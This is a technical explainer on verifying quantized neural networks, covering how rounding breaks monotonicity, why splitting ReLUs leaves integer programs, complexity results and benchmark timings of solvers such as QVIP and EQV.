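A function is monotone if raising its input never lowers its output (or never raises it). Verifiers rely on monotonicity to compute bounds from a few inputs. When the bounds are inconclusive, verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases until each case is easy. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, but a network of rounded neurons can lose monotonicity. Splitting its ReLUs also no longer produces easy cases.

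### Rounding one number preserves order

If a ≤ b, then ⌊a⌋ ≤ ⌊b⌋, and the clamp preserves order too. Raising an input with a positive weight therefore never lowers a quantized neuron's output, and raising one with a negative weight never increases it.

This makes interval bounds easy to compute. In the example network of *QVIP*, one neuron divides 9x₁ − 20x₂ by 16, rounds to the nearest integer and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 63. Suppose x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. The output is largest at x₁ = 14 and x₂ = 0, where 126/16 = 7.875 rounds to 8. It is smallest at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 6, where the sum is negative and the clamp gives 0. These two evaluations give the neuron's exact range. Repeating this layer by layer gives valid bounds for the whole network, although they may be loose.

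On some floating-point hardware, increasing one of the numbers being added can lower the computed sum. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, tested the matrix circuits of NVIDIA's A100 graphics processor, which probably add nine numbers in one operation. With eight of the numbers set to 1 and the ninth to 33,554,430, the result was 33,554,436. Raising the ninth number by 2 lowered the result by 4, to 33,554,432.

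The larger number, 2^25, has a higher exponent. The circuit aligns all nine numbers to the highest exponent before adding them, so the ones fall below the last bit it keeps. Mikaitis proves that such circuits can violate monotonicity when they add four or more numbers, whereas circuits that round correctly after every addition, or only once from the exact sum, can't. On the affected hardware, evaluating a neuron at its two extreme inputs can give wrong bounds. Integer addition doesn't have this problem as long as nothing overflows.

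### Sums of rounded terms can go up and down

Each neuron in a quantized network is monotone in each of its inputs, but rounding can make the whole network non-monotone even when it would be monotone in exact arithmetic. For example, suppose a network has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ⌊5x/8⌋ and ⌊x/2⌋, and an output neuron that subtracts the second value from the first. In exact arithmetic, the output is x/8, which increases with x. With rounding, the output falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 5 to 6.

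| x | ⌊5x/8⌋ | ⌊x/2⌋ | Quantized output | Exact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Neither hidden value decreases as x grows, but they jump at different inputs. The output rises when ⌊5x/8⌋ jumps alone and falls when ⌊x/2⌋ jumps alone.

Suppose the property is that the output is at most 0.8 for x from 4 to 6. Checking both ends is enough for the idealized network, because an affine function on a segment is largest at one of them. The outputs there are 0.5 and 0.75, so the property holds. The quantized network outputs 0 at both ends but 1 at x = 5, so the property fails. With several inputs, an affine function takes its largest value at a corner of the allowed box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one. In a quantized network, the largest value can be anywhere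 in the box.

Rounding also hinders counterexample searches that follow the network's slope, because a rounded function has slope 0 everywhere except at its jumps, where it has no slope. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* therefore uses a copy of the network that rounds when it computes values but ignores the rounding when it computes slopes. This gives the search a direction, but it can be the wrong one. In the example, the slope without rounding is always 1/8, yet moving from x = 5 to x = 6 lowers the output.

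### More bits can destroy robustness

A network that is robust with few bits can lose its robustness with more. Giacobbe and colleagues show this with a network of seven neurons: one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The hidden neurons do not depend on the input. They perform a fixed calculation on the constant ½, and the result feeds into the top output. The bottom output equals the input, and the larger output determines the predicted class.

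All weights and biases are multiples of ½, so even one fractional bit can represent them exactly. The intermediate results need more bits, and the network rounds them towards zero:

| Step | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
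| Multiply by 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Multiply by 8 (top output) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With one fractional bit, 3/4 rounds down to 1/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the top output is too high. With two bits, 3/4 is exact but 3/8 rounds down to 1/4, so the top output is too low. With three bits, every value is exact.

Now take the input 3/2, which belongs to the top class at every precision, and allow changes of up to 1. The bottom output can then reach 5/2. This is more than 2 but less than 3 and 4, so the network is robust with one or three bits and not with two. For the input 9/2, which belongs to the bottom class, and changes of up to 2, the results are reversed:

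| Fractional bits | Top output | Input 3/2, changes up to 1 | Input 9/2, changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Robust | Fails at 5/2 and 7/2 |
| 2 | 2 | Fails at 5/2 | Robust |
| 3 | 3 | Robust | Fails at 5/2, but not at 7/2 |

(The published paper says that the bottom output never exceeds 3/8 and 1/2 in the robust cases. These are the values of the last hidden neuron, and the argument needs the top outputs, 3 and 4.)

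The idealized network behaves like the three-bit version, so verifying it would give the wrong answer for the two-bit network on both inputs. The mismatch between real-valued and quantized networks also occurs between two bit-widths, so neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample reliably carries over to a higher or lower precision.

Rounding to the nearest value can break monotonicity even for a single number. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. The last result assumes that ties round up, since 5/16 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/8. Rounding down gives 0, 1/4 and 1/4. Extra bits never lower a number that is rounded down, because every value available at the lower precision is also available at the higher one. With rounding down, breaking monotonicity requires a negative weight, as in the seven-neuron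 network. If that network rounds to the nearest value instead, its top output is still non-monotone, at 0, 4 and 3 with one, two and three bits.

Robustness is monotone in the size of the allowed changes, however. A network that withstands changes of up to 10 (a radius of 10) also withstands changes of up to 5. *QVIP* uses this to find the largest radius at which a network is robust. If the network is robust at radius 1 but not at radius 33, binary search finds the limit with five more queries. The same method can't find the smallest sufficient bit-width, because a network could be robust at 6 and 10 bits but not at 8.

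The seven-neuron network shows that the order can break, but not that it usually does. In experiments with networks trained for quantization, *QVIP* found that more bits could greatly improve robustness even though accuracy stayed similar. Giacobbe and colleagues found that methods that ignore the exact rounding gave false results more often with fewer bits.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* found that quantized networks were less robust than their originals to small input changes but more robust to large ones. However, it counted queries the solver left undecided as robust, and the quantized networks had more of these. Their advantage for large changes may therefore partly reflect the solver's limits.

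### Why splitting ReLUs works for idealized networks

Branch-and-bound starts by relaxing the whole problem. If the result is inconclusive, the solver picks a ReLU whose weighted sum can be positive or negative and considers the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its own relaxation error disappears, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes. The solver then computes new bounds for each case, discards any case where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again.

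*Learning to Split* (2025) explains why branch-and-bound often needs far fewer cases than there are activation patterns. Tighter bounds can show that other ReLUs are always active or always output zero in the current case, so the solver doesn't have to split them.

For n ReLUs, the search ends after at most n splits along any branch. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that in the worst case the search reaches every activation pattern, and each pattern leaves only a linear program. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) likewise bases its guarantee of a definite answer on splitting every ReLU that can switch between active and inactive.

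The bounds must take the conditions of each case into account. *Fast and Complete* (2020) warns that branch-and-bound can fail to decide a property even if it considers every case and all its bounds are sound. This can happen with the earlier network that computes the distance between two inputs from 0 to 1, whose output is never negative. When only the first ReLU is active, the output is x₁ − x₂, which could be as low as −1 if x₁ and x₂ could take any values in that range. The lower bound rises to the correct value, 0, only if the solver uses the condition for that case, x₁ ≥ x₂, which a linear program can include as a constraint.

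### Fixing the ReLUs leaves an integer program

Fixing the activation pattern of a quantized network leaves the rounding in place. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* encodes each ReLU or clamp with 0-1 variables, which splitting fixes. It encodes rounding with the two inequalities of a strip and an integer variable. This variable remains after the solver has fixed every ReLU, so each case is an integer program instead of a linear one.

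Alsmann and colleagues remark that hardness is often linked to discrete values, since linear programs can be solved in polynomial time over the real numbers but are NP-complete with integer unknowns. A reduction from the NP-complete subset-sum problem shows that integer inputs alone make verification hard for quantized networks.

In subset sum, one is given positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and a target T, and must decide whether some of the integers add up to T. The corresponding network has n inputs and a single neuron, which computes

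a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ.

The input condition is 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, and the forbidden output is T. Since the inputs are integers, each is either 0, which omits a number, or 1, which selects it. The query has a counterexample exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to T.

No subset of 6, 10 and 15 sums to 22, because the possible sums are 0, 6, 10, 15, 16, 21, 25 and 31. With real inputs, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.4 give 22. A real-valued solution exists whenever the target T lies between 0 and the sum of all the numbers.

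The neuron in this reduction has a shift of 0, so rounding has no effect. Its sum is never negative and always stays below the cut-off, so clamping has no effect either and there is no ReLU to split. An idealized network with few ReLUs is easy to verify however many inputs it has. Unless P = NP, this does not carry over to quantized networks, because the quantized query is NP-hard even if no ReLU ever switches.

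Subset sum is hard only if the numbers can be large. With 784 inputs and weights up to 255, the sum is at most 199,920, and a program can list all reachable sums in about 157 million steps by adding one input at a time. But with several outputs, the problem is hard even if the weights are only 0 and 1. The exact cover problem, which is NP-complete, is to choose sets from a list so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. Each input can represent a set, and each output can count how many chosen sets contain a particular element. The forbidden outputs are those in which every count is 1.

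Each rounded neuron adds another integer unknown. A network with 784 integer inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, one of the sizes in *QVIP*'s experiments, has 74 rounded values. The inputs determine all of these values, so rounding doesn't increase the number of possible solutions, but it does make the relaxation looser.

Branch-and-bound on a quantized network still terminates if the solver also splits the input ranges, because there are only finitely many inputs. But the worst-case number of cases to check is far larger than with splitting ReLUs. The 64 hidden neurons have about 10^19 activation patterns. If each of the 784 pixels may change by one brightness level in either direction, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, images.

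### Four neurons whose rounding errors cancel

A small example shows how close to a complete enumeration this can come. Let x be an integer from 0 to 255, and let four hidden neurons compute

- t₀ = ⌊x/4⌋
- t₁ = ⌊(x + 1)/4⌋
- t₂ = ⌊(x + 2)/4⌋
- t₃ = ⌊(x + 3)/4⌋

The outputs of the four neurons always sum to x, a fact known as Hermite's identity. For x = 6, they give 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. If x = 4q + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3, then r of the neurons output q + 1 and the rest output q, so the total is 4q + r.

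Suppose the property is that the sum of the four values exceeds x by less than 1. This holds for the quantized network, where the sum always equals x, but fails for the idealized network, where the sum is (4x + 6)/4 = x + 1.5.

The strip around each staircase gives (x + i − 3)/4 ≤ tᵢ ≤ (x + i)/4. Adding these inequalities for all four neurons shows only that the difference lies between −1.5 and 1.5. To tighten this bound, the solver has to divide the values of x into smaller ranges, or boxes. Splitting ReLUs doesn't help, because none of the neurons switches between its two modes.

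Smaller boxes don't help if the solver uses only the strips, because the strips allow exact division at every x. The next table shows the largest difference that two stronger relaxations allow. One also bounds each neuron by the lowest and highest values it can take in the box. The other uses the smallest convex region around each neuron's possible input-output points.

| Values of x in the box | Strips with lowest and highest values | Smallest convex regions |
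|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.17 |

In a box with two consecutive values of x, only one of the four neurons jumps, so the lowest and highest values fix the other three. The strip still allows the fourth neuron to be 0.75 too high at the lower value of x, which gives the entry 0.75.

The relaxation proves the property once the allowed difference is below 1. With strips, a box can therefore contain at most two values, so an 8-bit input needs 128 boxes. With the smallest convex regions, a box can contain four values, so the input needs 64. Each additional bit doubles both numbers, so a 16-bit input needs 32,768 boxes with strips and 16,384 with the smallest convex regions.

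The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose there are n 8-bit inputs, each with its own four neurons, and the property is that the sum of all n differences is less than 1. If two inputs each range over two values, the strips allow a total of 1.5, which is too large to prove the property. A box can therefore contain two values of only one input and a single value of each of the others.

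| Inputs | Possible inputs to the network | Boxes with strips | Boxes with smallest convex regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | about 2.1 billion | about 134 million |

With strips, the solver needs half as many boxes as there are possible inputs. Splitting on the neurons' integer values doesn't avoid this, because fixing ⌊x/4⌋, for instance, only restricts x to four neighbouring values.

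### What cuts and individual bits add

A cut is a linear inequality that every integer solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. Solvers can derive cuts by adding up known inequalities and rounding the constant. In the example, the strips give t₀ ≤ x/4 and t₁ ≤ (x + 1)/4, and therefore

t₀ + 3t₁ ≤ x + 3/4.

Both x and the left side are integers, so the extra 3/4 can be dropped. Three other combinations of neurons work in the same way:

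| Bound from the strips | Cut |
|---|---|
| t₀ + 3t₁ ≤ x + 3/4 | t₀ + 3t₁ ≤ x |
| t₁ + 3t₂ ≤ x + 7/4 | t₁ + 3t₂ ≤ x + 1 |
| t₂ + 3t₃ ≤ x + 11/4 | t₂ + 3t₃ ≤ x + 2 |
| 3t₀ + t₃ ≤ x + 3/4 | 3t₀ + t₃ ≤ x |

Adding the four cuts gives 4(t₀ + t₁ + t₂ + t₃) ≤ 4x + 3, so the sum exceeds x by at most 3/4. This proves the property for every x at any bit-width. Rounding the constant once more gives a sum of at most x. Five cuts per input are therefore enough to replace all the boxes.

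Unlike the tightest inequalities for single neurons, each of these cuts combines two neurons, so together they can express that the rounding errors cancel.

The bit-vector encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues represents each bit of a number, so a solver can instead split on the last two bits of x. This gives four cases, one for each remainder r when x is divided by 4, with x = 4q + r. If r = 1, for example, the neurons give q, q, q and q + 1, which add up to x. In each case, every rounded value is an exact linear function of q, so there is no rounding error left to relax. Four cases are enough at any bit-width. Splitting a range can't produce these cases, because a range that contains two numbers with the same remainder also contains the numbers between them.

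Neither method removes the general difficulty. If a neuron adds up many inputs and shifts the result right by two places, the remainder can depend on the last two bits of every input. For 784 inputs, there are 2^1,568 combinations of these bits. Cuts can replace many cases with a few inequalities, but the solver has to find useful cuts among a huge number of candidates. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties have no short proof of any kind, even one that combines cuts with reasoning about bits.

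## What the theory explains about real solvers

In 2021, verification tools for quantized networks could handle only much smaller networks than tools for idealized ones. Henzinger and colleagues argued that this gap was not only due to inefficient methods, citing their PSPACE-hardness theorem as evidence that the problem itself is harder. That explanation fits neither the bit-widths in use nor most of the published running times.

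### Why the theorem doesn't apply to 8-bit networks

The theorem is about numbers whose width can grow exponentially with the length of the query. Deployed networks use 4, 8 or 16 bits per number, and they grow by adding neurons. At a fixed width, any input that violates the specification is a short certificate, so the counterexample query is in NP, even with bit-vector specifications.

In the proof, 8-bit numbers allow only three universal variables, which are easy to remove from a quantified formula by writing out all eight combinations of their values. The resulting SAT problem is about eight times as long. With 16-bit numbers, the proof allows four universal variables, which have sixteen combinations.

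The experiments in the 2021 paper also don't need the rich specification language. They test robustness, which only compares output scores.

At fixed width, both problems are NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. That claim is too strong if it refers to running time, because NP-completeness guarantees only a polynomial-time translation between the two problems. If a translation replaces each ReLU with ten yes-or-no decisions, the query becomes only about ten times longer, but for 20 ReLUs the number of combinations rises from about a million to about 10^60.

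Because of the hardness results, a tool that accepts any width and any bit-vector specification can't translate every query into SAT in polynomial time unless NP = PSPACE. If shifts are written in binary, the NEXPTIME-hardness derived earlier rules out such a translation without any assumption.

### Hours per image in 2020

Giacobbe and colleagues published the first complete method for networks with more than one bit per number. They translated each query into a bit-vector formula for the solver Boolector. Their network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They checked robustness on 300 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with a radius of 1 for the first 200 and 2 for the rest, and allowed 16 hours per query.

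| Bits | Median time | Increase over the previous width |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 4.9 times |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.5 times |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 1.6 times |

Giacobbe and colleagues say that solver runtime roughly doubles with each bit, though the growth slows down. Even steady doubling wouldn't be evidence for PSPACE-hardness, because each extra bit adds unknowns to the formula, and runtime that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns is normal for NP-complete problems too.

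These times depend heavily on how the formula arranges its sums. The table is for sums in a balanced tree, which adds the products in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. When an equivalent formula for the same network and property added the products one after another, the median at 6 bits rose from 18 minutes to 3 hours 25 minutes, and Boolector ran out of time on every query at 7 bits or more.

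Every method in the study finished at every bit width for 244 of the 300 images. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At 6 bits, they proved 99% of the tested images robust, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out. The real-valued solver Reluplex failed on the idealized version of this network because of numerical instability. Giacobbe and colleagues note that researchers at the time often evaluated real-valued tools on fewer than 1,000 neurons, so a gap between real-valued and quantized solvers was not obvious at this size.

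### The same queries in seconds

Henzinger and colleagues kept Boolector but simplified the formulas. They computed an interval for every neuron and used it to remove cases of the clamp that can't occur. They also gave each variable only as many bits as its interval requires and reused the results of multiplications (for example, 6x is 3x shifted left by one place). On MNIST, the median time fell from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds, counting only the queries that each version solved.

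A year later, *QVIP* replaced the bit-vector formula with an integer linear program. The next table shows the share of robustness queries each method solved on a 6-bit MNIST network, with 96 to 99 images per radius.

| Radius | Bit-vectors, 2020 encoding | Bit-vectors, 2021 encoding | Integer program, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 2% | 74% | 100% |
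| 4 | 1% | 56% | 100% |

The first two columns come from the 2021 paper, which doesn't state a time limit. *QVIP* allowed two hours per query and reran the 2021 tool under that limit, with almost the same results as in the table.

The two papers describe this network differently. Henzinger and colleagues give its layers as 784, 64, 32 and 10, which matches their count of 52,650 parameters. *QVIP* lists the network it took from them as 784, 64 and 10. The difference matters because on a 6-bit network with the layer of 32, the 2021 tool solved only 42% of the queries at radius 1 and none at radius 3 or 4. *QVIP* solved 24% at radius 4, using 28 threads. The 56% in the table may therefore be for the smaller network.

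*QVIP* compares its method with the 2021 tool on the same networks, images and machine, so the comparison is well controlled. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the 2021 tool solved no queries at radius 4, while *QVIP*'s method solved 81% with a single thread. On queries that both solved, *QVIP*'s method was about a hundred times faster. The complexity of the problem hadn't changed, so a large part of the gap in 2021 must have come from the methods.

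### Wider numbers can make verification easier

If the width were the main obstacle, 10-bit networks should be harder to verify than 4-bit ones. *QVIP* mostly found the opposite. These are the shares it solved within two hours for networks with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, using about 50 images per entry:

| Radius | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
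| 6 | 26% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 75% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 89% | 74% | 74% | 100% |

At radius 6, the solved queries took an average of about an hour with 6 bits and half a second with 8 bits.

The likely reason is how close each query is to the limit of the network's robustness. *QVIP* found queries hard when the radius was near that limit, and easy when it was well below, where a proof is simple, or well above, where counterexamples are plentiful. Its 8- and 10-bit networks were more robust than the others, so a radius of 6 was far below the limit for most images. This also explains why the 6-bit column falls and then rises. However, *QVIP* trained a separate network for each bit width, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width.

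Exponentially wide numbers also can't explain why binarized networks are hard to verify, since their numbers have a single bit. According to *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard observed in 2020 that verification scales even worse for these networks than for real-valued ones.

### More neurons are harder

The same paper presents EQV, a tool that combines integer programming with bound propagation and a gradient-based search for counterexamples. Its networks use PyTorch's default quantization, which normally means 8 bits, although the paper doesn't state the width for its experiments. With 30 minutes per query and 100 MNIST images, EQV left these shares undecided:

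| Radius | One hidden layer of 100 | Two of 100 | Two of 256 | Two of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 8 | 0% | 16% | 51% | 82% |
| 12 | 8% | 37% | 72% | 92% |
| 16 | 8% | 34% | 49% | 78% |

The quantization scheme is the same throughout, so the increase from left to right comes from the size of the network, as one would expect from an NP-hard problem in which every neuron adds decisions. Running the integer program and the bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

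Most of EQV's progress came from avoiding the full search. With a five-minute limit, the integer program alone timed out on 97 of 100 images for the largest network at radius 4. Adding bounds reduced this to 16. On the network with two layers of 256, 99 images timed out at radius 16 with or without bounds, but the search for counterexamples reduced this to 50.

EQV also did far better than *QVIP* when the two were tested on networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. With a radius of 8 and a limit of five minutes per image, *QVIP* timed out on all 100 images, while EQV timed out on two. The comparison is only rough, because *QVIP* doesn't support PyTorch's quantization and the two tools therefore had to verify networks with different weights.

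### Causes that fit the measurements better

For an idealized ReLU neuron, a solver only has to decide whether the neuron is active, whereas EQV's integer program for a quantized neuron needs an integer variable for the rounding and two yes-or-no decisions for the clamp, one at each end.

Henzinger and colleagues measured how much the clamp matters by switching off one improvement at a time on their 391 MNIST queries:

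| Switched off | Queries solved | Total time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Minimal widths for variables | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |
| Simplification of the clamp | 88 | 83.2 h |

Most of the gain came from simplifying the clamp and from the interval analysis that supplies its bounds. Switching off either one reduced the number of solved queries by about 70%. Neither is specific to rounding, since solvers for idealized networks also use bounds to show that a ReLU can't switch. Trimming the widths of the variables, which targets the bits directly, allowed three more queries to be solved. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that this trimming and the reuse of multiplications create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the fast local search that Boolector tries first.

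The arithmetic also adds work. An idealized solver treats a weight as one coefficient in a linear equation, but a bit-vector solver that falls back on SAT has to build a circuit for every multiplication and addition. The network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons has 52,544 weights, and its sums are roughly 20 bits wide. Adding up the products therefore takes about a million one-bit adders, not counting the multiplications.

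Small details of these circuits can greatly affect how long a solver takes. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which checks quantized networks with the bit-vector solver Bitwuzla, found that negative numbers slowed the solver down significantly. To avoid this, it split the weights into positive and negative parts, so that each sum contains only non-negative terms.

*QVIP* avoids these circuits because an integer program treats each number as a whole. But fixing every clamp still leaves an integer program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one.

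At a fixed width, all of these overheads increase the query's size at most polynomially, so they don't change its complexity class, but they can still make the difference between a solver taking seconds and taking days.

### Exact solvers in 2026

Much of the engineering effort goes into solvers for idealized networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes their main benchmark, an annual competition. One entrant, NeuralSAT, took part in every benchmark of the regular track without tuning. It learns from conflicts as a SAT solver does, but reasons about ReLU cases and uses linear bounds and linear programs to rule them out. Solvers for idealized networks can thus use SAT techniques without building circuits for the arithmetic. NeuralSAT also runs on GPUs, whereas the experiments with *QVIP* and EQV ran on CPUs.

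The time limits also differ. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives branch-and-bound verifiers 150 seconds per query, compared with two hours in *QVIP*. On some of its benchmarks, its bounds without branching did better than β-CROWN and BICCOS, two strong verifiers that combine branching with cuts.

The exact tools of 2021 to 2024 are still the usual reference points for quantized networks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) cites *QVIP* as the exact method for low-bit networks and proposes moving verification to Ising solvers, which search for the lowest-energy state of many interacting two-valued variables. Debbas and colleagues cite *QVIP*, EQV and the 2021 tool, but their method bounds the quantization error and doesn't decide every query.

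Other recent work addresses different problems. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who change bits in the network rather than in its input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* concerns networks that use floating-point arithmetic instead of small integers.

The results for quantized and idealized networks are hard to compare because the networks, radii, time limits and hardware all differ. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* comes closest to a fair test by running verification queries on four quantized networks and their real-valued originals. More queries were left undecided for the quantized versions, and the paper concludes that they might be harder to verify. But the two kinds of network need different encodings, so the test can't separate the effect of rounding from that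 of the solver. The result supports a practical gap but doesn't show that the two problems belong to different complexity classes.

### Would succinct automata make better solvers?

Alsmann and colleagues suggest, as future work, building solvers on the automata from their PSPACE proof, which read all numbers one bit position at a time. They report no implementation or running times.

The method saves memory when numbers are very long, but image classifiers have short numbers and many neurons. For the 6-bit network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the automaton would read only about eight positions, because the pixels have 8 bits. At each position, however, it would read one bit from each of the 784 pixels, and its state would need a carry for every neuron. With weights from −32 to 31, a carry in the first hidden layer can reach about 25,000 in either direction and needs 16 bits.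 The carries for that layer's 64 neurons alone take 1,024 bits, which allows 2^1,024 different states.

A solver would therefore need a compact way to represent huge sets of states, as symbolic model checkers do. The approach looks more promising for small networks with short weights and very wide inputs, because the state stays small while a SAT solver would have to write out every bit.
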